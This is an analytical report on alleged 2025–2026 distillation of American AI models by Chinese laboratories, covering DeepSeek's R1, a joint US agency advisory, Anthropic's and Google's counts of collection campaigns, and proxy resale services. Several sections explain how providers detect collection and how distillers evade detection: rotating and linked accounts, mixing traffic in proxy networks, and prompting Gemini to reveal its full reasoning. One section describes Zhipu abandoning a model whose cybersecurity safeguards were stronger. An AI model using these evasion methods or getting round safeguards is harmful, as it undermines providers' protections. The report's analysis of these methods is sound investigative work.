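Soon after V3's release, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of copying, though many took it as proof, because the mistake is about as likely whether or not DeepSeek collected ChatGPT's answers. A model trained on web text learns to produce what usually comes next, and in 2023 and 2024, pages that showed an AI assistant stating its name were far more likely to contain "ChatGPT" than "DeepSeek". Developers correct this during fine-tuning with examples about the model's identity, and R1's fine-tuning data included such a category, called "self-cognition". If a developer uses too few of these examples, the model may call itself ChatGPT even though the developer never sent OpenAI a request. A developer that did collect ChatGPT's answers could delete every mention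 of the name with a simple search.

A better test would compare OpenAI's logs with the DeepSeek model's output. If the model reproduced long passages that OpenAI had sent to one suspicious account and that had never appeared on the web, copying through that account would be the obvious explanation. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

If reinforcement learning explains R1's performance, other laboratories should be able to get similar results without training on a closed model's outputs. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the Nature paper, said that attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was probably good enough on its own. He added that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. Replication can show that DeepSeek didn't need those examples, but it can't establish whether DeepSeek used them.

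But the method depends on the base model. If all 16 attempts at a problem are wrong, they get the same mark, and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. The base model has to get a problem right occasionally before reinforcement learning can make success more frequent. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* raises the possibility that V3-Base guessed so well partly because its training data included OpenAI text. In that case, OpenAI's models would have contributed indirectly to R1's reasoning, even though nobody at DeepSeek had set out to copy them.

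DeepSeek tested part of this objection on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems. The version that Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions solved 7.9 percent, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, solved 9.3 percent. Because Qwen2-Math-7B was released before o1, the improvement cannot have come from o1's reasoning, but it could have drawn on step-by-step solutions by older OpenAI models if the base model's training data included any. The score is also far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent.

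R1's scores also suggest that deliberate copying would have helped most with answers to ordinary requests. Two tests in the paper show that the stages after R1-Zero greatly improved these answers but barely changed the model's mathematics.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 24.7 | 87.6 |

OpenAI's answers would have been most useful as examples of good writing and conversation, which DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples doesn't cover. DeepSeek attributes the improvement to its own fine-tuning data and a final round of reinforcement learning, and the scores are also consistent with that explanation.

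Some traffic from DeepSeek to OpenAI would be unsurprising even if DeepSeek had copied nothing, because its researchers report using GPT-4o to judge the safety of models' answers and GPT-4 Turbo to grade open-ended ones. They used these grades to evaluate finished models, which is common practice. The volume of traffic would help to distinguish such evaluation from distillation. DeepSeek's in-house safety test has 1,120 questions, so judging even a dozen models on it would take about 13,000 requests, whereas a fine-tuning dataset could take hundreds of thousands. "A large amount of data" suggests the larger volume, but it is hard to be sure without a figure.

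The reports together make it fairly likely that people at DeepSeek collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Microsoft noticed the traffic before R1 made DeepSeek famous, and OpenAI later described DeepSeek employees' accounts and code. The public evidence that those outputs were used to train R1 is much weaker, and the published reinforcement learning method is enough to explain R1's mathematical reasoning.

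### The advisory and its dates

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory describes an organized DeepSeek campaign, running since at least late 2024, to generate training data for models including R1. It says DeepSeek distilled data and capabilities from twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

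That period doesn't fit the list. Most of the twelve models did not exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, and some came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek kept updating both lines, though, so the advisory may refer to later versions. The table matches each of ten listed models with the DeepSeek release that followed it.

| Model in the advisory | Released | Next V3 or R1 release | Time between |
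|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | about 8 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | 6 weeks |
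| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | about 2 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 | 9 weeks |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any product name. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025, although the first could also be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

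Later versions account for much of the list. DeepSeek could have trained the May 2025 update of R1 on outputs from Claude 3.7 and the two Gemini models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out about two weeks before V3.1, which left very little time to collect their answers and train on them, but DeepSeek could have used those answers for the experimental V3.2 it released on September 29. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same day, so within the V3 line, DeepSeek could have used its outputs only for the finished V3.2 in December.

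Even a later version would not fit the stated period, because DeepSeek could not have distilled GPT-5 before August 2025 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September. Perhaps the agencies gave the wrong end date, or combined a list from one investigation with a period from another. The error is a reason to be careful with the details, because the advisory presents no logs or other records to check them against. But the campaign may still have been real, and intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

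The list also gives little support to the original suspicion about R1. It doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the model that R1 most resembled. The agencies write in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific capabilities they list include legal work, question answering, coaching, creative and occupational writing, and agentic functions (tasks in which a model takes several actions by itself). Mathematics and programming are not among them. The listed capabilities are closer to the abilities that improved between R1-Zero and R1 than to the reasoning that made R1 famous.

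DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

### The $5.6 million figure

The advisory also disputes the best-known number in the whole affair. The NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. They cite DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which arrives at the figure by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

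$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ hours} \times 2 \text{ dollars per hour} = 5{,}576{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

About 2.66 million of those hours went into the initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens, another 119,000 into training the model to handle longer texts, and only 5,000 into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The report states that the total covers only V3's official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total is also a notional price, because DeepSeek had its own chips.

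The figure leaves out the cost of acquiring data, as the agencies say, but DeepSeek never presented it as the full cost of developing a model. It became misleading mainly when people compared it with American companies' entire budgets. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* describes the more important objection, which Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, made in early 2025. He said the total could be "much higher" because the figure covered only the final, successful run. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the chips for earlier stages of development could have cost more than $1 billion.

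Distilled data would have made a much smaller difference. That version of V3 came out in December 2024, before most of the models on the advisory's list, so DeepSeek could not have paid for their outputs to train it. A rough upper estimate is the cost of buying as much text as the entire fine-tuning dataset DeepSeek later used for R1. That dataset has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, that much text would have cost about $259,000, less than 5 percent of $5.6 million. The total would be higher with charges for hidden reasoning and lower with a cheaper teacher such as GPT-4o.

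The agencies may have meant to include the money that American developers spent building the teacher models, which doesn't appear in DeepSeek's accounts. If DeepSeek relied heavily on OpenAI's models, $5.6 million would greatly understate the cost of producing a model like V3 without a stronger one to learn from. That argument depends on how much DeepSeek copied, which the advisory doesn't quantify.

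The objection about purchased data would be stronger if applied to R1's own training cost, which the advisory does not mention. CTV News reported that DeepSeek first disclosed this cost in the Nature paper. It was $294,000 on top of the cost of V3-Base, including $10,000 of computing to create fine-tuning data with DeepSeek's own models. If DeepSeek had generated all of that data with OpenAI's o1 instead, the $294,000 would have nearly doubled.

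## The campaigns that Anthropic and Google reported in 2026

OpenAI gave no figures when it accused DeepSeek in 2025. In 2026, Google and Anthropic published counts of the requests that they believed others had sent to copy their models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave the first count, for Google's Gemini, on February 12. Eleven days later, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

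In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). The largest figures are in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The table lists every campaign for which Google or Anthropic gave a count, and most of the counts are minimums.

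| Reported | Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| February, by Google | not named | not given | 100,000 prompts | not given | reasoning in languages other than English |
| February | DeepSeek | not given | 150,000 | part of about 24,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| February | Moonshot | not given | 3.4 million | hundreds, part of the same 24,000 | multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
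| February | MiniMax | not given | 13 million | part of the same 24,000 | coding, use of tools |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | software engineering, multi-step reasoning |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | nearly 5,000 in one of two groups | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 during one ten-day period | reasoning traces |
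| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | not given | reasoning traces |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 during one ten-day period | reasoning traces, grading, computer security |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | more than 1,500 | coding sessions, grading |

The June entry for capabilities comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The other two laboratories in the September report are SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic gave no counts for either and linked both to the trade in resold access.

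### Reading the counts

Adding the two Alibaba figures would count some exchanges twice, because both include the traffic from May 1 to June 5, which is 36 of the 45 days in the June count. If traffic was steady over those 45 days, about 23 million of the 28.8 million exchanges in the June count are also in the September figure. The total from late April to the end of July would then be about 157 million, not 180 million.

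The same arithmetic leaves about 128 million exchanges for the eight weeks after June 5, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the June count. Anthropic doesn't say whether Alibaba more than tripled its daily collection after early June or whether Anthropic later found accounts that it had missed the first time.

The periods also differ by company. Moonshot's figure of 23 million exchanges covers three months, while DeepSeek's 12.1 million covers two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Zhipu and 20,000 for Xiaomi. Those two weeks may have been unusually busy for DeepSeek, but it sent about 80 times as many exchanges in that time as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

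An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot's traffic included customers' questions that it passed to Claude, and Anthropic can say only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build research software and to design training tasks for reinforcement learning.

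These other uses matter less for a campaign as large as Alibaba's. Even if Alibaba kept only one exchange in a hundred, it would have had nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Google's count differs because it covers attempts that Google says it largely thwarted. The sender tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google inferred from the wide range of subjects in the questions that the goal was to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages. It says its systems recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

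Google named no company, but wrote that private firms and researchers around the world had made similar attempts. It also wrote that in 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) lists Google among the developers that accused Chinese companies in February, but Google's account of distillation doesn't single out China. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's publication a self-assessment in which the company is both victim and hero. This is a reason for caution about the claim that the defence worked, since only Google knows how many of the prompts got through.

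### How Anthropic recognizes collection

Anthropic looks for a very large number of requests concentrated on a few skills, prompts that repeat the same structure, and subjects that would be especially useful in training a model. None of these signs is conclusive alone, because a company that automatically tests its own product can produce similar traffic.

One difference is that someone running tests usually repeats the same few hundred questions, so that results are comparable from week to week, while a distiller needs a steady supply of new questions. It can produce them by making thousands of variations on one template. The distinction isn't perfect, because a company may have good reasons to process thousands of similar documents, as an insurer would when sorting claims.

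Links between accounts are harder to explain innocently, because unrelated customers may ask similar questions but don't usually share a payment method. In the February campaign, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, spreading work over many accounts so that the operation runs faster and attracts less attention.

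The number of requests per account is a poor indicator of distillation. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A single programmer whose software works through a long task can also generate hundreds of requests in a day. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 customer requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or fewer than six a day per account.

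Moonshot's traffic would have been difficult to spot by its content too. The questions came from real customers, so they were probably as varied as any other group's. A filter trained to find thousands of similar prompts would have detected little of the traffic, and Anthropic probably needed the links between accounts to find the operation.

### Connecting accounts to a company

After Anthropic finds a group of linked accounts, it still has to work out who is using them. Proxy services make this difficult because one service may serve many customers at once. Anthropic says it compares internet addresses, the technical infrastructure behind the requests, and metadata (information sent with a request besides its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

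In the most specific claims, Anthropic says that metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and that metadata in Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If these claims are right, they are strong evidence of who sent the requests. They don't establish that management ordered the collection, although millions of exchanges would be a lot for employees to buy on their own initiative. Anthropic hasn't published the metadata or explained what matched.

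Evidence from timing is weaker. Chinese laboratories release models so often that almost any period of heavy traffic comes shortly before a launch by one of them. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered, and then extended, a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model in order to gather developers' sessions for use with Claude. It points out that most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending. But companies often use free trials to attract customers, so the timing doesn't reveal much about Xiaomi's intention.

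Shared accounts add some uncertainty to the table. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, and some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore had to divide the traffic from these shared accounts among the companies, and a mistake would count one company's exchanges as another's, even if the total was correct.

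The content of requests can also suggest what a laboratory wanted. In February Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably teaching its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. An American company would have less use for such material. The requests therefore fit the attribution to a Chinese laboratory, but they don't point to DeepSeek in particular.

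### MiniMax, from collection to launch

Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore follow the requests as they came in, compare them with MiniMax's public product plans, and then see the finished model go on sale. The campaign focused on agentic coding and on using and coordinating tools, and it accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges in the February disclosure.

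Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half of its traffic to it. An automated collection system would make such a quick change easy, since it may need little more than a new model name and can reuse its old questions. MiniMax had a good reason to hurry, because better answers make better training material and its own model wasn't finished.

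A new release therefore gives its developer only a short head start over anyone collecting the model's answers. The distiller still needs more than a day to filter the answers, train on them and test the result. But it can begin at once, whereas a competitor without access to the new model has to find out for itself how to make similar improvements.

The switch alone is weak evidence of copying, since ordinary customers often move to a new model on the day it comes out. The fraudulent accounts, the concentration on a few skills and the metadata are stronger evidence against MiniMax. Anthropic couldn't tell from its own logs which answers MiniMax trained on or how much they helped, just as OpenAI couldn't with DeepSeek.

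Anthropic did not name the new Claude model or the MiniMax model. Both launches were public, but without the names, others cannot look up the release dates to check the sequence of events.

### Zhipu's search for a less guarded teacher

According to Anthropic, Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, rotated through 273 accounts to collect reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 during ten days in June. Zhipu sent the traces back to Claude to clean up for training its GLM models. It also had Claude grade answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests.

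Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 that month, according to *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Much of the June material probably came too late for that model and would have been more useful for a successor.

Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu began a separate campaign to improve its models' computer security skills. Its researchers used public collections of software vulnerabilities to make capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately insecure system to find a hidden piece of text. These exercises are well suited to distillation because a program can check whether the solver found the text, so the distiller can easily discard failed attempts.

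Zhipu first tried to get solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which are stronger than those on Anthropic's other models, made its answers much less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Zhipu instead collected solutions from the leading model of another American laboratory, which Anthropic didn't name, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

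Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose those two models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". It doesn't explain how it knows their reasons. The account is good publicity for Fable, whose safeguards kept Zhipu from using its preferred teacher. But it also shows that Zhipu could still use one of Anthropic's own models for the project. If a developer protects only its best model, distillers may switch to its next best model or to a competitor's.

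### What an outsider can check

People outside Anthropic can check very little of this, because they don't have its logs. For a network of fake dating apps in the same September report, Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of the apps, which other investigators can look up and search for connections. It published no comparable list for the distillation campaigns, perhaps to avoid showing the laboratories which of their accounts it had recognized.

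The three February counts add up to 16.55 million, which fits the stated total of over 16 million. The figures for Zhipu are less consistent. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleaning process over ten days in June. It also attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over the same period and said that most were for cleaning, which would mean more than 1.5 million. The 770,609 count may cover only one part of the process.

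The account numbers for Alibaba are also hard to reconcile. In June Anthropic reported almost 25,000 accounts, but in September it described two main groups, the first with nearly 5,000. The second group may have been much larger, or Anthropic may have counted differently. These discrepancies are reasons not to treat the figures as precise, but they don't suggest that the campaigns were invented.

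Repeating the companies' figures doesn't make them more certain. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the September figures for Alibaba and attributes them to Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank that studies technological competition, describes its counts as "provider-reported allegations". Its total of 44.8 million exchanges is slightly lower than the sum of the company figures it lists, 45.35 million, probably because SCSP added Alibaba's 28.8 million to the rounded February total of 16 million.

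The companies and agencies with which Anthropic shares technical details, including other AI laboratories and cloud providers, could provide better evidence by comparing Anthropic's findings with their own records. If a cloud provider had independently traced the same accounts to Alibaba, that would be much stronger evidence than another newspaper quoting Anthropic. Anthropic says that partners confirmed some of its February findings, but it didn't name the partners or say which findings they had confirmed.

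Claims about distillation can go beyond the published evidence. In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the claims about Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model, and some pointed to its technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

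Anthropic's September report supports part of what Kratsios said. In it, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale between May and July, but names Opus as the target. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable or its more restricted sister model, Mythos, and the one it describes is Zhipu's. Kratsios may have had other information, but there is much less published support for the accusation that Moonshot copied Fable than for the accusation that it copied Opus.

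### Replies, and the question of timing

The accused companies have said little. When TechInformed covered the February accusations, none of the three laboratories had responded. Alibaba didn't immediately answer Reuters in June, and it hadn't replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek didn't answer a question sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*.

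A company that had copied Claude would have good reason to say nothing, but the companies' silence isn't an admission, because an innocent company would find it hard to clear itself without opening its training data to inspection. Alibaba does sometimes answer accusations; SCSP notes that it denied a separate one about supplying AI chips.

Others have defended the companies. Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Global Times in June that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and hold back China's progress. Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the seven laboratories. On September 9, the day before Anthropic's report came out, China's Commerce Ministry rejected similar allegations by US agencies as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called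 distillation a common and neutral technique and accused Washington of a double standard.

That defence doesn't deal with the false identities. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, acknowledged to Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation too, but objected that competitors who do it without permission may be able to charge less.

American critics pointed to Anthropic's own conduct and the timing of its disclosures. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Anthropic faced a separate case over scraping Reddit content, and that Washington was already debating tighter limits on exports of AI chips and cloud services. He wrote that the accusations would probably strengthen calls for new rules. The June letter had an even clearer political purpose. Anthropic sent it to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export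 controls, before a planned hearing on AI. The company asked the government to "penalize bad behavior" and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York.

In February, Anthropic openly linked distillation to export controls, which it said it had always supported. It argued that people who don't know about the copying will take the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that the controls have failed. In Anthropic's view, that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

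The argument explains why Anthropic would publish its findings during a debate about exports, but the counts support only part of it. They are evidence that Chinese laboratories wanted Claude's answers enough to go to great trouble to get them. They don't measure how much the student models improved, so they can't show how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

Anthropic's interest in export controls is more a reason to doubt its interpretation of the traffic than to doubt that the traffic existed. The disclosures also carried a commercial risk for the company, because investors may wonder how long it can keep its lead if a rival can copy Claude through fake accounts. Osmonbekov (2026) connected this question with Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

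## Resold access and the trade in stored conversations

The laboratories in Anthropic's September report generally reached Claude through proxy services, which Chinese customers call transfer stations. A proxy service runs a server outside China that receives customers' requests, forwards them to Claude through accounts the service controls, and returns the responses. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay.

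These services operate openly on sites such as Taobao, GitHub and Telegram. Qian (2026), of the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that American officials misread the market when they describe the services mainly as tools for distillation, because ordinary customers far outnumber the handful of AI laboratories that use them. A White House memo of April 23, 2026, for example, warned that Chinese entities were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models.

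### Who buys, and why

The customers include students, professors, programmers, hobbyists and companies that build Claude into their own products. Some buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals. Many want Claude for programming. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

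Resellers serve customers who can't easily buy access from Anthropic, which asks for a phone number and a credit card from a country it serves. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve any company more than half owned by firms based in China, wherever that company operates. Price is another reason people use resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of 17 services that resell access to leading models, mentions researchers who have little money and are under pressure to publish.

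Chinese law doesn't permit most of this trade either, because a company must register an AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. According to Qian, most transfer stations skip both steps and go unpunished, although larger ones face more risk.

In February Anthropic described one of these businesses, a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. The company called such networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it closes. This network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. An account that sends fifty versions of the same question stands out, but much less so if it also sends a thousand requests from programmers fixing their own software.

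The figure of 20,000 therefore refers to accounts, not distillers. Many people may share one account, and a service may spread one customer's requests over many accounts.

### How the price gets so low

A common price is one yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for one dollar, or roughly 14 percent of the official price at about seven yuan to the dollar. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90 percent. Chinese developers explain the discount with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that the operator profits from the same customer in three ways.

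The operator starts by getting cheap access, which may come from free credit for new accounts, other people's unused allowances, or discounts meant for companies and universities. It can also split a $200 subscription among several customers, because the full allowance would cost far more than $200 at the API's price per token. Some operators use stolen credit cards and pay almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how common this is. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

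Some operators also cheat customers, who may ask for Claude Opus and get an answer from a smaller Claude model or a Chinese open-weight model labeled as Opus. Qian reports that in the audit, access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37 percent on a medical test on which Google's official API scored 83.82 percent. Customers may also pay for more tokens than if they bought directly. In a long conversation, a developer normally charges very little for text the model has already processed, but the customer loses that saving when the proxy moves the conversation to another account.

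The last source of profit is the conversations themselves. Every request and response passes through the operator's server, which can keep a copy. Records of programming sessions are especially useful for training because they contain real problems, the model's attempts, and often the user's indication of which attempt worked. Several Chinese developers have said that operators offer cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from these records.

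An example with invented costs shows how that could work. Suppose an operator spends $12 to get tokens officially priced at $100 and sells them for $10, losing $2. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, so $100 buys four million tokens, or 400 long answers of 10,000 tokens each. The operator could recover its loss by selling copies of those answers for half a cent each. A laboratory that got such answers from Claude at the official price would pay 25 cents for each, so it could pay the operator several times half a cent per answer and still save money.

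The laboratory would get less for its money than if it had chosen the questions itself. The operator might also cheat by labelling a much weaker model's answers "Opus".

Public evidence of this trade is thin. Qian wrote in May that nobody had verified whether operators systematically sell their records, or to whom. She found several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear source, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Uren, who relies on her article, states more firmly that transfer stations sell records to Chinese model makers. In September, Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer but did not identify the sellers or say how many transcripts were sold.

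### Customers' questions as training material

SenseTime is one of five laboratories that Anthropic accuses of obtaining conversations that began with somebody else's question. They did so in different ways.

| Laboratory | Whose questions | Who sent them to Claude | What the user received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | customers of its Kimi models | Moonshot | Claude's answer, presented as Kimi's |
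| DeepSeek | its customers who used certain coding tools | DeepSeek | Claude's answer, presented as DeepSeek's |
| Xiaomi | customers of its MiMo models | Xiaomi, in a later replay | MiMo's answer |
| SenseTime | users of apps and routing services | the apps and services | Claude's answer |
| MiniMax | customers of a proxy service | a shell company | an answer from a Claude or OpenAI model |

Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests mostly to Claude Opus. The customers had asked for a Chinese model and unknowingly got an American one, the reverse of what happens to someone cheated by a transfer station. Moonshot built a system to extract Claude's reasoning from the exchanges it saved.

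The arrangement is useful to a distiller because customers supply new questions from real work every day. Customers may also credit Kimi with Claude's answers. Another possible motive is a shortage of computing power, since forwarding questions to Claude reduced the load on Moonshot's own chips. A shortage would explain the forwarding but not the system for extracting reasoning. Anthropic does not say what share of Kimi's customers were affected.

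DeepSeek was more selective. It checked incoming requests for signs of a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, then sent some of those requests to Opus. These tools let a model read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes, so they produce the long working sessions that distillers want most. A shortage of computing power alone would have given DeepSeek little reason to choose requests by the software behind them. But it may have had a commercial motive, since programmers who got better answers were more likely to stay.

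Xiaomi's own MiMo model replied to its customers, and Xiaomi stored the conversations and later ran them through Claude. Customers did not receive Claude's answers, so even someone who could tell the two models apart by their style would have noticed nothing. Xiaomi used Claude to turn the stored sessions into training material by reconstructing the software environments in which developers had been working, rewriting long conversations in a cleaner form, inventing further conversations between a developer and a model, and grading answers. A reconstructed environment is useful for reinforcement learning because the student model can attempt the same task many times.

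### Buying transcripts instead of sending requests

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors. The users had reached Claude through other companies' apps or routing services, which give customers access to many models through one account. Those intermediaries recorded the conversations and sold them.

A resold conversation may have been lawful when it took place. Suppose a programmer in Germany uses a coding app whose maker has an ordinary account with Anthropic, and Claude helps the programmer with a billing system. Six months later, the app's maker sells its records to a vendor, which sells them to a laboratory in China. The programmer has broken no rule, and Anthropic could not have foreseen the resale from the original request.

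Purchased transcripts are much harder to police than fake accounts. Anthropic can't identify a laboratory that only buys transcripts by looking for linked accounts or repetitive prompts. The laboratory may never have opened an account, sent Claude a request or agreed to Anthropic's terms, so a court would have to decide whether those terms bind it. If Anthropic discovers the sale, it can close the seller's account, but it can't recall the transcripts, and the seller can sell them again to another laboratory.

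SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned about SenseTime's purchases, but this work may well have revealed them. A buyer that used its own model to write the software would have left less evidence, so there could be other buyers that Anthropic hasn't found.

A laboratory can also act as the intermediary. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that has no obvious connection to MiniMax and does not disclose its owners. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax probably created the service to collect conversations for training.

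The choice of models is weak evidence for that conclusion. People in China use proxy services to reach models they can't buy directly, and they don't need one for MiniMax's, so a business interested only in resale might offer the same list. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, but a Chinese AI company would have reason to hide its role in an unlicensed business that competes with its own products, whether or not it kept the conversations. Anthropic did not name the shell company or publish the evidence that MiniMax owns it, and it did not report finding transcripts from the service in MiniMax's training data.

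If Anthropic is right, MiniMax had proxy customers pay for its training data. A distiller using fake accounts has to buy every answer, whereas the owner of a proxy service charges its customers for them. The case also limits Qian's objection to the official view of proxies, because a laboratory can build a proxy service for its own purposes even if most of the market developed to serve ordinary customers.

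### Customers who only want the product

A request that arrives through a proxy service does not show that the sender is distilling a model. SCSP says so explicitly in its October report, which is otherwise highly critical of Chinese laboratories. Most of Qian's customers want working code or a well-written document. They break Anthropic's rules on where it offers Claude, but they are not training a competing model.

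Heavy use alone does not show that someone is distilling a model either. The operators of the fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report relied on Chinese proxy networks, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for their invented personas in two weeks. That is nearly 170,000 a day, not far below the average of 200,000 exchanges a day that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu. The operators aimed to defraud lonely people, and Anthropic reported no sign that anyone trained a model on the messages.

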